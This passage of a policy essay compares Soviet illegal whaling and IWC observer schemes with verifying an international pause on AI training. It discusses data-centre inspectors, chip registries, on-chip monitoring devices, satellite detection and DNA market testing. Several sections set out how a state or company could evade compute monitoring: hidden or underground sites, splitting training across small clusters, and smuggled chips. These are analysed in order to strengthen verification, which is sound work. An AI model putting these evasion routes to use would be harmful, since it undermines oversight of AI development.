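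Nobody has reliably estimated the extent of Soviet misreporting after 1972. Mikhalev and his colleagues suggested that further work might clarify it, and Brownell and colleagues wanted someone to find out whether enough records survive. Brownell's group was particularly worried about Antarctic minke whales, because the IWC's scientists had treated Soviet catch figures from those years as reliable when they assessed that species.

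The collusion is easy to explain. The Soviet Union and Japan had agreed to place observers on each other's whaling fleets. The Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan at sea, so a Japanese observer who stopped an illegal hunt would have reduced his own country's supply. Japan had been falsifying its sperm whale lengths too, and it may have feared that if its observers reported strictly, Soviet observers would do the same. Years of competing for the same whales had not made the two countries strict with each other. In Berzin's memoir, the editors put "monitoring" in quotation marks when they describe the arrangement.

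### Observers or empty seas?

Even so, the huge unreported catches stopped. The table shows what the three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic actually caught in the last four seasons before the scheme began, when their quota was less than 1,000 Blue Whale Units. Sperm whales did not count toward the quota.

| Season | Catch in Blue Whale Units | Sperm whales |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 2,674 | 5,441 |
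| 1969–70 | 2,570 | 7,424 |
| 1970–71 | 2,405 | 6,742 |
| 1971–72 | 2,134 | 11,221 |

The catch in units was falling by about 7% a season, presumably because whales were getting scarcer. At that rate it would have taken another ten seasons to fall to 1,000 units, so scarcity alone doesn't explain why large-scale cheating stopped when it did. The Soviet Union also kept most of its fleets for several more years, so it still had the ships to cheat with. Sperm whale catches jumped in the final season, possibly because the fleets saw it as their last chance. Ivashchenko and Clapham think the Soviet side probably knew that unrestricted whaling was about to end.

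Scarcity matters more for the protected species. In 1962 Soviet scientists already described three humpback populations as "almost completely wiped out". Five years later, scientists on the two North Pacific fleets wrote that the Gulf of Alaska, the Bering Sea and the waters around the Aleutian Islands had lost all their value for whaling. *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* also concludes that the damage was severe by the time the observers started work. The observers therefore deserve little credit for saving humpbacks, because so few were left.

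Some of the improvement came only from the lower minimum length for sperm whales. From 1960 to 1971, the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* fleet killed an average of 461 female sperm whales a year. From 1972 to 1975, with observers in place, it killed 1,038 a year, according to data in Clapham and Ivashchenko. Many of the whales killed in the later period would have been illegal under the old limit.

The observers probably deserve most of the credit for ending the catches far above quota, but much less for the fall in catches of protected whales. A crew can hide one blue whale from a lone observer during a party, but it can't easily hide that the fleet is catching twice its quota for months. Inspectors in a data centre might likewise deter a training run that occupied the whole building but miss one on a few racks. Opportunities for illegal whaling also shrank as whales became scarce, whereas the supply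 of chips keeps growing, so inspectors could not count on opportunities for cheating to shrink.

### Who appoints the inspectors, and who pays them

The 1963 agreement, which was never used, was better designed than the exchange that replaced it. Each government would have nominated as many observers as it had expeditions, and the IWC would have appointed one to every expedition. Based on the 1962 fleets, Japan and Norway would each have supplied seven observers, the Soviet Union four, Britain two and the Netherlands one. The IWC would have paid each observer £750 for the season. Observers were to take instructions only from the IWC, although their own governments could add to their pay.

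The agreement also let each government nominate one observer for every foreign expedition. A Soviet factory ship could have carried four foreign observers, so a crew that colluded with the Japanese observer would still have faced a Norwegian, a Briton and a Dutchman. But by 1966, after years of delay, Britain and the Netherlands no longer had a share of the Antarctic catch, which left fewer countries that might have sent a less friendly observer.

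An agreement between the United States and China would start much like the 1972 exchange, with the two main parties inspecting each other. Each would have stronger reasons to expose the other than Japan ever had to expose the Soviet Union. But if both ran small secret programmes, each might prefer to overlook the other's, at the expense of all the countries that had stopped. The obvious safeguard is to give third countries the right to add an inspector to any visit. This would be difficult because few people outside the leading companies understand their systems, and risky because each extra inspector could leak information.

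If a company hired and paid its own auditors, they would be closer to the Soviet national inspectors, who worked for the same ministry as the whalers. A common fund would be better. The 1963 agreement split the cost of the observers among the whaling countries, half by quota and half by number of expeditions. A fund for data-centre inspectors could charge each company or country in proportion to its chips.

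### How many inspectors, and where

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 working hours a week, which requires at least four full-time inspectors, or about five allowing for holidays. Two posts at each of 50 large data centres would need around 500 people. That is affordable for an industry of this size, but there aren't 500 trained data-centre inspectors today.

Inspectors at data centres would have an advantage over the whaling observers because they would not have to live with the people they were inspecting. Soviet voyages lasted seven or eight months, and Ivashchenko and colleagues point out that a conscientious inspector had to spend that time confined with a crew whose bonuses he was threatening. They regard this as a basic weakness of observer programmes in fishing as well as whaling. Data centres are on land, so inspectors could sleep elsewhere, work in pairs from different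 countries and change sites every few months.

Cameras would reduce the number of inspectors needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech arrangement that could start immediately if governments allowed it: inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips, and install security cameras to make sure none leave. A camera over the deck of the factory ship would have recorded the blue whale even if the observer was drinking, though someone outside the fleet would have had to watch the film. In a data centre, cameras can show only where the chips are, because a rack training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

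The choice of sites matters as much as the number of inspectors. The 1963 agreement covered only expeditions to the Antarctic, so it would have done nothing to stop Soviet fleets from secretly killing sperm whales in the North Pacific. Inspectors verifying an AI pause will be tempted to concentrate on the largest data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training a model across several sites, so several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

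A challenge inspection, which one party can demand at short notice at a place of its choosing, could cover sites that have no resident inspectors. It is poorly suited to catching a training run in progress, because a developer with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in six hours. Given a day's notice, the developer could finish the run, move the model elsewhere and restart the permitted work. Challenge inspectors should look for evidence that is hard to remove overnight, such as unlisted chips or cables that bypass the monitoring equipment. A government could refuse to let them in, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that other countries could then presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

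### Devices on and beside the chips

People and cameras can't see what a chip is calculating, so most proposals add monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, interviewed 18 experts and describe three technical approaches. First, the chips could keep a trustworthy record of their work. Second, devices on the network could intercept the data that chips send each other and check it against the work the operator has declared. Third, sensors could measure something physical, such as power use, while separate secured computers repeat samples of the declared work.

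Records made by the chips might leave the smallest margin of error, but the inspecting government would have to trust whoever designed and manufactured the chips, which for China would often mean an American company. Existing chips might also be too insecure and need replacing. Operators could instead add some types of network devices and sensors to the chips they already own, after both sides had examined the equipment.

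The simplest idea may be to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from customers, but they would be too slow for training across groups, which requires the groups to keep exchanging adjustments to the model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the company's code.

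A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the model consists of a trillion numbers and each adjustment takes two bytes, so one full exchange is two terabytes. Over a link of one megabyte a second, which could carry around 250,000 words or pieces of words each second, that exchange would take 23 days. If the developer could compress it a thousandfold, it would take about half an hour, and a run of 10,000 exchanges would last 230 days, so cheating would be slow but still possible.

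Slow links between groups of chips wouldn't stop a developer from training inside a single group. By the earlier arithmetic for small clusters, a group of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months but would need around 50 years to reach 10^26. Slow links would therefore work much better for a pause with a high threshold than for the strict ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

Another device would sit beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. It could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it may communicate with. Engineers call the general design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A device could also prove roughly where the chip is by answering signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond,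 so if the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. Each device would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the device's place.

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The results published in 2026 are more modest. Kimpson's current sensor monitored only one chip, and MIRI's system for rival governments is still a draft. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described those working on such technology as a small group of engineers.

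Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and the external devices until research advances substantially. They also worry that, even if the devices work, equipment that can restrict what a chip does gives power to whoever controls it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it for enforcement. The whaling observers never posed that danger, because the 1963 agreement denied them any authority to interfere with the hunt.

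Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start, because governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. This seems right, but the first inspections would then have to be the most intrusive, when the two sides trusted each other least.

### What inspectors may see, and whom they tell

On paper, the whaling observers of 1963 could watch all operations freely, check the species, size, sex and number of whales, and examine every record immediately. The governments risked little by agreeing to this, because inspecting a dead whale would not help a rival catch more. The equivalent in a data centre would be the right to read the code and copy the model. A competitor could use both, and a hostile government might learn about military or intelligence work running on the same chips.

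Governments are unlikely to give inspectors unrestricted access to their computing sites. A more realistic agreement would let inspectors go anywhere in the building but see very little of what is on the machines. They could count chips, trace cables and check seals in person, while a device checked the code and reported only whether the work matched the declaration. For military work, governments could set aside a declared site with too few chips to break the limit, where inspectors would only count the chips and check the connections. This compromise would fail if a military site needed enough chips to train a large model. The parties would then have to choose between keeping the military work secret and maintaining the pause.

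The whaling agreement gave observers less freedom in reporting. An observer who saw a violation had to notify the ship's manager and its senior national inspector in writing. If he judged it serious enough, he then informed the IWC's secretariat and enclosed their explanation. He could use the ship's radio only for open communication, which the crew could hear. An inspector in a data centre should have a private line to the body that appointed him and be free to use it before the operator knows what he has found.

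Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access could see far more than inspectors who only count chips and trace cables. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, so a training pause would have to require it.

Companies would probably ask to remove sensitive passages from an inspector's report, sometimes with good reason, since details of how they train their models could help competitors. Under the 1963 agreement, the ship's manager could attach comments to the observer's report but could not remove anything before it went to the IWC. A pause could follow the same rule, with the full report going to the body that runs the inspections and a shorter version to the public.

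## Finding what was never declared

A data centre's log can balance while a secret site runs elsewhere. To find that site, a verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from declarations. In whaling, such evidence came from fleets that were too big for their quotas, whale meat on sale in shops, and rivals who watched the whalers operating outside the IWC.

### Four fleets for a fifth of the catch

In 1958 the Soviet Union surprised the other whaling nations by announcing a large expansion of its Antarctic whaling. They offered it 20% of the catch if it added no more than three fleets in the next seven years, and it accepted. For three seasons, from 1959 to 1962, it officially kept to 3,000 Blue Whale Units a year, while the number of its Antarctic fleets rose from two to four. Ivashchenko and Clapham think the original two could easily have taken all 3,000 units, and they find it curious that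 nobody officially raised the matter at the IWC.

The secret catch figures support them. The 25,000 humpbacks that two Soviet fleets killed between 1959 and 1961 equaled 10,000 units, or 5,000 a season, not including other species. In 1966–67 the Soviet Union had a quota of 1,067 units for three fleets. One of them, the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, caught 1,018 units, along with 3,487 sperm whales that didn't count toward the quota.

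Other governments didn't have those figures, but they knew how many fleets each country sent and what share of the catch it had agreed to, so they could have divided one by the other.

| Share of the Antarctic limit per fleet | Japan | Norway | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4.7% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 1964–65 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 1966 | 11.7% | 11.4% | 10.2% |

In 1962 this calculation would have given no reason to suspect the Soviet Union, because every country had too many ships. By 1964–65 a Soviet fleet had about 30% less quota than a Japanese or Norwegian one, which should have prompted questions, but the gap narrowed two years later. The size of the ships would have been a better guide. The new Soviet factory ships were the largest anyone had built, and some worked with more than 20 catcher boats. A Norwegian whaler could have used his own catches to estimate what such a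 fleet would take in a season, then compared that with its quota of 750 units.

Anyone who did so could also have explained the result away. Other countries may have assumed that the Soviet fleets ran at a loss, since a state industry didn't have to cover its costs. When people saw Soviet ships arriving in the region too early or leaving too late, the Soviet side said they were stopping in the tropics to train harpooners. Neither explanation was absurd, and nobody had the job of testing them.

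The whale populations provided stronger evidence. In 1963 the IWC "took note" of the Committee of Three's finding that deaths had risen very sharply among the humpbacks that feed south of Australia. Ivashchenko and Clapham consider large illegal catches the only plausible explanation. Land stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand had to close because so few humpbacks were left. Officers on Soviet ships could not have altered this evidence, but it became available only after the humpback population had collapsed.

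AI has no close equivalent of the missing humpbacks, because a secret training run doesn't deplete a population that other countries are counting. Comparing capacity with permitted work carries over better. During a pause, a government that kept building data centres much faster than its customers' traffic grew would be in the same position as the Soviet Union in 1961. Its explanations would be just as plausible, since it could be expecting more demand or preparing for the end of the pause.

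An agreement could therefore require each party to justify any surplus capacity by a set date, with extra inspections if it can't. It could also limit the surplus directly. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production. The cap would have to be fairly tight, because the cap in the 1958 deal allowed the Soviet Union to build far more ships than it needed to catch its quota.

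### A laboratory in a hotel room

In the early 1990s, the conservation group Earthtrust suspected that traders were selling illegal whale meat in Japan. It asked the biologists Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi whether they could identify the species of a piece of meat and where it came from. Palumbi told BioWorld in 1994 that they had said yes and then needed about a year to devise a practical method.

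*Evolutionary Trees from the Tabloids and Beyond* describes how researchers went to Japan in 1993 and bought many samples of meat that shops labelled only as "whale". Rules on moving whale tissue across borders stopped them from taking the meat home, so they did much of the genetic work in their hotel rooms. They extracted the DNA, copied it many times, and read a stretch that differs a lot between whale populations. They compared each sample with DNA from known whales and drew a family tree, which placed every piece of meat beside its closest relatives.

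A large group of samples matched minke whales from Antarctic and Australian waters. Levinton recounts in *The Return of the Molecular Sleuth* that other samples matched humpbacks. One matched a minke whale from the North Atlantic, which suggested that somebody had imported it against international rules.

A surprising result could have a legal explanation. Palumbi and another biologist, Frank Cipriano, matched a piece of meat from Japan to a particular whale, a cross between a blue and a fin whale that Icelandic whalers had harpooned in 1989. Iceland was then whaling under the exemption for research, and Japan had objected to the trade listing that would have kept the meat out. The test identified the source of the meat, but determining whether anyone had broken a rule required the permits and trade records.

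### From 289 pieces of meat to 827 whales

Finding meat from a protected whale species in a shop shows that somebody killed at least one of these whales. To estimate how many, biologists adapted a method for counting wild animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If they later catch another 100 and find marks on ten, the lake probably holds about 1,000 fish. In a market, a DNA profile can serve as the mark, because two pieces of meat with the same profile came from the same whale.

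Baker, Cooke and colleagues applied this to South Korea in *Estimating the number of whales entering trade using DNA profiling* (2007). The country had no whaling programme, but fishermen could sell whales that drowned in their nets if they reported them to the maritime police. A single adult minke whale could sell for up to $100,000 wholesale. Buyers visited shops, restaurants and market stalls in three coastal cities 12 times between 1999 and 2003 and collected 341 products. Of these, 289 were North Pacific minke whale, from 205 different animals.

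The fish calculation needs one change, because whale meat sells out. The group assumed that the amount left from each whale shrinks by a constant proportion every month. The chance that a survey in month *t*₂ finds a whale that reached the market in month *t*₁ is then

*p* = 1 − exp(−*α* e^(−*β*(*t*₂ − *t*₁)))

where *α* stands for how thoroughly that survey covers the market and *β* for how fast the meat disappears. The purchases gave a *β* of 0.38 a month, which means that half of a whale was gone after 1.82 months. After six months, the gap between some of the surveys, only about a tenth was left. The buyers found just ten whales in more than one survey, though they also found some whales at several shops in the same survey.

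The model's best estimate was that 827 minke whales had entered the market in five years, while the Korean government had reported 458. A simple count would not have revealed the discrepancy, because the buyers identified only 205 whales, fewer than half the number reported.

The estimate of 827 whales has a standard error of 164, so even a figure two standard errors lower (499) would exceed the official 458. A second estimate, based only on whales that turned up in different surveys, was 679 with a standard error of 241, which puts the official figure within one standard error. However, simulations of the Korean market suggested that the method usually gives an answer 12% to 24% too low. Under-reporting looks likely, but its extent is less clear. The estimate also does not show how many of the whales drowned in nets and how many were hunted.

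A 2001 rule change in Japan made the market tests more credible. It let fishermen sell whales caught in their nets if they registered them, and reported catches rose from 29 minke whales in 2000 to 137 in 2003. The right to sell might have tempted fishermen to catch more, but the new figures were close to what market tests had suggested for the years before the change. Officials from Japan and Korea had earlier rejected an estimate of 100 to 150 whales a year for the two countries together as implausibly high, but by 2003 their own reports added up to 224.

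### Who may test the meat?

A DNA register would replace these estimates with a direct check. It would hold the DNA profile of every whale that may legally be sold, and an inspector could compare any piece of meat with those profiles. Meat that matched none of them would come from an undeclared whale.

Japan and Norway both set up registers, but Baker, Steel and colleagues reported in *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* (2010) that neither had agreed to share its register with an independent authority. The team bought 13 pieces of whale meat from restaurants in Seoul in 2009. Four were Antarctic minke, a species that doesn't live in the Northern Hemisphere. One piece of fin whale matched meat that researchers had first bought in Japan in September 2007. The odds of a chance match were about seven in 100 billion.

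The group could make that match without the Japanese register only because Japan's research programme had taken just 13 fin whales in three seasons and earlier surveys had collected 80 fin whale products from Japanese shops. For a common species, the register would have been almost indispensable. The group formally asked Japan for access to it and suggested that an independent laboratory review the comparison.

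Governments had discussed a shared system for years. In negotiations over a future inspection scheme, the IWC's chair proposed national registers and market sampling under international oversight. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 October 2016* (2016) records that the talks reached an impasse, which the IWC acknowledged in 2007.

The whaling countries have since refused to discuss market monitoring at the IWC. In the IWC's *Statements on the Agenda*, published in 2020, Iceland, Japan and Norway said that monitoring markets was "outside the jurisdiction and competence" of the organisation. Their scientists would not join the discussion, and they wanted nobody to submit documents about marketing whale meat. Iceland and Norway repeated this in the IWC's *Statement on the Agenda* after Japan left, and noted that Japan still agreed. All three said they would keep voluntarily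 providing technical information about their registers.

Their legal argument has some force, because the 1946 convention regulates hunting and a separate convention governs trade in endangered species. But evidence of illegal hunting also turns up in shops, and the alternative is for each country to check itself. The Institute of Cetacean Research's *Market Monitoring Survey* explains that Japan's government entrusts the whole monitoring system, both the register and the shop surveys, to the institute. This arrangement can catch dishonest traders, but it gives other countries little protection if the government itself is dishonest.

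Outsiders could go on testing anyway, because anyone could order whale meat at a restaurant without a permit. Campaigners against whaling often paid for the work or helped with it. The International Fund for Animal Welfare funded the analysis of the Korean surveys, and Greenpeace helped collect samples. Their involvement gave the whaling countries an easy reason to dismiss the DNA results, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Parties to a training pause could avoid both problems by agreeing at the start that the verifier may buy and test AI products anywhere, and by naming the laboratories whose results they will accept.

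### Why a model's origin is harder to prove

The diner in Seoul could take the meat to a laboratory for a DNA test, and a whaler can't change a whale's DNA. Someone who pays to use an AI model usually receives only its answers. These are much weaker evidence of where the model came from, because its developer decides how it writes and what it replies when asked who made it. A developer can also make a new model sound like an older one by training it on the older model's answers.

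Tests may show that a model is more capable than any permitted training run should have made it, but they can't easily show whether the developer trained it secretly, stole it or found a better algorithm. There is also no reliable way to work out from a model's answers how many operations its training took.

A verifier who obtained the model's file would be in a stronger position. An exact copy of a registered model would have the same cryptographic fingerprint, and a lightly modified one would still share most of its internal numbers with the original. A register of approved models could therefore work inside monitored data centres, where a device could check each running model against the list. It would be much less useful for models that outsiders can reach only through the internet. Chips are better to trace because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories.

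### Four and a half million chips

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to work out who owns the world's advanced AI chips and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to judge how many could be hidden. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

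Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only 15% of the chips, though it deliberately left out smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the missing 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s, if connected in one place, could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

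A secret training run would need far fewer than a million chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be 0.05% of the total, so a registry could be 99.95% complete and still omit it.

Smuggling makes such gaps more likely. Smugglers have supplied some advanced chips to China despite American export controls. Only two of the eight proposals include a measure aimed specifically at illegal chip trading, although seven include a registry of where chips are. A registry that relies on sellers to name the final buyer will be wrong wherever a smuggler has given a false name.

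A Chinese company might run smuggled chips openly in a data centre at home and hide them only from American officials. If China joined a pause, its government could declare the chips, but that would mean admitting the smuggling and giving up a reserve that the other side could not count. An amnesty for every chip declared in the first few months would at least remove the first of these reasons not to declare them.

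New chips should be easier to control than old ones. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced logic. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore follow each chip from production to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this worked, a verifier would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

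Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can split a training run across sites. Governments should therefore start the registry before they agree on a pause. Every month of unregistered production adds to the stock of chips that somebody would later have to find.

### The Onassis fleet

A registry can cover only the countries and companies that take part in it. From 1950 to 1956 the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis operated the factory ship *Olympic Challenger* outside the IWC. Ivashchenko and Clapham call this pirate whaling rather than illegal whaling, because the IWC's rules did not bind the ship's operator.

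Working out who was responsible for the fleet was hard. The ship flew Panama's flag. Barthelmess (1996) found that a company in New York nominally owned the fleet and another in Panama handled the crew's contracts. Ivashchenko and Clapham name an operator in Uruguay. Between 94% and 99% of the roughly 600 men on board were West German. According to Barthelmess, the letterbox companies and frequent changes of responsibility confused even the crew.

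The fleet itself, a factory ship with 12 and later 16 catcher boats, was much harder to hide. Its rivals had good reason to watch it, and Japan's delegation gave the IWC documents proving that the fleet had killed whales in forbidden places and seasons. In 1954 Peru, which claimed the sea up to 200 miles from its coast, attacked the fleet with ships and planes and seized four vessels (press report, *PERU SHIPS, PLANES ATTACK WHALERS, SEIZE 4 VESSELS*). Onassis said he had ordered the fleet to stay outside that zone. American secret services, Norwegians and Germans eventually brought the venture down, according to Barthelmess's *Die Gegner der OLYMPIC CHALLENGER* (2010).

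Competing whaling countries, which lost money on every whale Onassis took, caught him without an inspection scheme. They were far quieter about the Soviet Union because they feared it would leave the IWC, whereas Onassis was an outsider with no vote there and so was much safer to accuse.

In the 1960s and 1970s Japan, an IWC member, also took part in joint whaling operations with countries that had not joined, and all the meat and oil went to Japan. Ivashchenko and Clapham think these operations were a way to whale without the convention's restrictions.

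An AI company could do something similar by setting up a subsidiary in a country outside the pause, or by renting chips there through a shell company. The rules would therefore have to cover people and money as well as buildings. Members could ban their own companies from doing training abroad that is prohibited at home, and could require anyone who rents out large amounts of compute to establish who the customer really is. Two of the eight proposals include such a customer check. Export controls would also help. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is crucial.

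### What a satellite can see

Training on chips that have disappeared from the records still uses a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, though it gives off no distinctive gas that distant instruments could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the signs change with the size of the site, at roughly one kilowatt per H100.

| Hidden site | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
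|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hardly: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

The largest of these sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is small for so much cooling equipment. The smallest would fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

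Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites detect sites above 10 megawatts reliably and that detection gets much worse below that. The evidence for this boundary is thin. It comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, but those had capacities of only 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the study provides little evidence about sites of, say, seven megawatts. They acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already be able to find them.

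Electricity records are a second way to find undeclared data centres, if the local utility cooperates. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most businesses use less at night. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw high, steady loads, and American officials have identified 137 such mines. One estimate from 2023, which was probably too low, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Inspectors could visit that many sites, but the same estimate gave 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as a site of that size.

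All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put the chips underground, or inside a factory that already has cooling towers and a large power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they don't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, and they say they have not investigated concealment thoroughly. Baker and colleagues at RAND count satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. They give more weight to intelligence work, which a country can do without anyone's permission. However, the findings are hard for third parties to check.

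The 10-megawatt boundary will also become less useful as chips improve. If a new chip performs twice as many operations for the same electricity, a site just under the boundary will hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

### Many small sites

A developer who wants to avoid large buildings can spread the chips across many small sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to register any cluster above 16 H100s, and it counts chips in different places as one cluster if they have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second or work together on the same job. Secretly linking the sites would therefore be illegal, but the owner of any one site could deny that it was part of anything larger.

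In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tried to measure this risk with a simulator that extends results from published experiments on training over slow connections to much larger runs. The results led MIRI to add a second limit. A cluster now also needs to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The old limit covered only speed, so an evader could fill an unregistered site with slower chips that had plenty of memory.

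MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and would require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of these tens of thousands of sites to set up and repair the machines. A surprise inspection of one site might also reveal its links to others. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep all this secret.

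That is convincing for a frontier-scale model, but not for a training run at the treaty's limit. By the earlier arithmetic, eight clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. Slow connections might raise the number of clusters needed to a dozen or two, still far fewer than tens of thousands. A small, trusted team could look after a dozen sites.

### Which limits could remote detection support?

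How much the gaps matter depends on how long a hidden site would need to break the rules. MIRI gives the top speed of an H100 as 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Suppose a hidden site achieves 40% of that, a little less than the half assumed earlier, because its operators can't easily call in outside help. Then 10,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in roughly 250,000 seconds, or three days. The table repeats the calculation for other site sizes and for the range of proposed limits.

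| Hidden site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s (0.1 MW) | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s (100 MW) | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Satellites are almost no help in enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s could break the limit in a month, and it would look like a hotel from above. Even a single container of chips could break it within a year. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is only slightly better, because a site just too small for satellites to find reliably could break it in about a month.

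Remote detection begins to be useful at a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The largest site that satellites are likely to miss would need most of a year to reach that limit, which gives a verifier time to find it in other ways. But a cheat who conceals a bigger site, with 100,000 H100s, would reach it in a month. Even that site would need 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, so 10^27 is the only one of the four limits that remote detection could support against a determined government.

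Several hidden sites working together would shorten all these times, so the total number of missing chips matters most. To ensure that any secret run takes at least 290 days, a verifier can lose track of at most 100,000 H100s under a limit of 10^27, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million chips, counting each as one H100. That number falls to 10,000 under a limit of 10^26, and to only 100, or one chip in every 200,000, under a limit of 10^24. No registry is likely to be that accurate, especially if it starts with millions of chips whose owners nobody has yet traced.

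The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It found that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. That may well be right for agreements about large data centres. But satellites could help to enforce only the two loosest limits in the table, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. A stricter pause would have to rely on counting chips almost perfectly and on informants who had worked at the hidden sites.

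## Protecting witnesses and records

Thousands of people must have known that Soviet fleets were killing protected whales. Ivashchenko and colleagues report that each of the two largest fleets carried more than a thousand people, and anyone on the processing deck could see which whales came up the slipway. Yet the first public disclosure came in 1993, 45 years after the cheating began. Others could check that disclosure because a few biologists had kept papers they were supposed to burn.

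### The papers in the potato cellar

The Soviet whaling industry needed true figures because bonuses depended on output and biologists used the measurements to predict where whales would be. Most of the fleets therefore kept two sets of records, a true one for domestic use and a false one for the IWC, according to KCAW's *The secret history of Soviet whaling* (2014).

Scientists could keep the whale passports, the forms with the true details of each kill, for a few months while they wrote the season's report. Then they had to destroy the forms, usually by burning them. Only two or three copies of the report went into the archives.

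Dmitriy Tormosov, a biologist on the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy*, considered this an unacceptable waste of data. He quietly told his colleagues to save their passports, and when the collection reached tens of thousands of pages, he moved it into his potato cellar, Pacific Standard reports. He saved more than 57,000 passports covering 15 years of whaling. Scientists later used them to show that the sperm whale lengths Japan reported were false.

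Tormosov took a real risk, but he kept the papers at home and sent nothing abroad while the Soviet Union existed. A pause agreement would need people to report violations as well as preserve the evidence, and reporting is much more dangerous.

### A question about right whales

The disclosure began by chance. Peter Best, a South African biologist, wanted to study pregnancy in right whales but could find records of only 13 fetuses, because the species had been protected since 1935. His American colleague Robert Brownell mentioned the problem to Alexei Yablokov, a Russian whale biologist, who offered data on several hundred more, according to Clapham and Ivashchenko, or about 150, according to Pacific Standard. Even the lower figure meant that Soviet whalers had killed at least one or two thousand right whales, while their government had admitted to killing four in the Antarctic.

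By 1993 Yablokov was an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin. That November (December in one account) he told a conference of marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas, that the Soviet Union had whaled illegally for decades. He followed this with a short paper in *Nature* in 1994. He didn't yet know how wrong the official figures were, so he and Brownell turned to four biologists who had sailed with the fleets: Tormosov, Alfred Berzin, Vyacheslav Zemsky and Yuri Mikhalev. Together they reconstructed most of the Antarctic catch.

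The Russian delegation protested when Yablokov took the data to the IWC. According to an introductory note to a report by Yablokov, the Foreign Ministry and the State Fisheries Committee charged him with passing state secrets, though no other source confirms this. The editors of Berzin's memoir write that leading supporters of the illegal whaling destroyed much of the surviving data to keep it from becoming public under Yeltsin.

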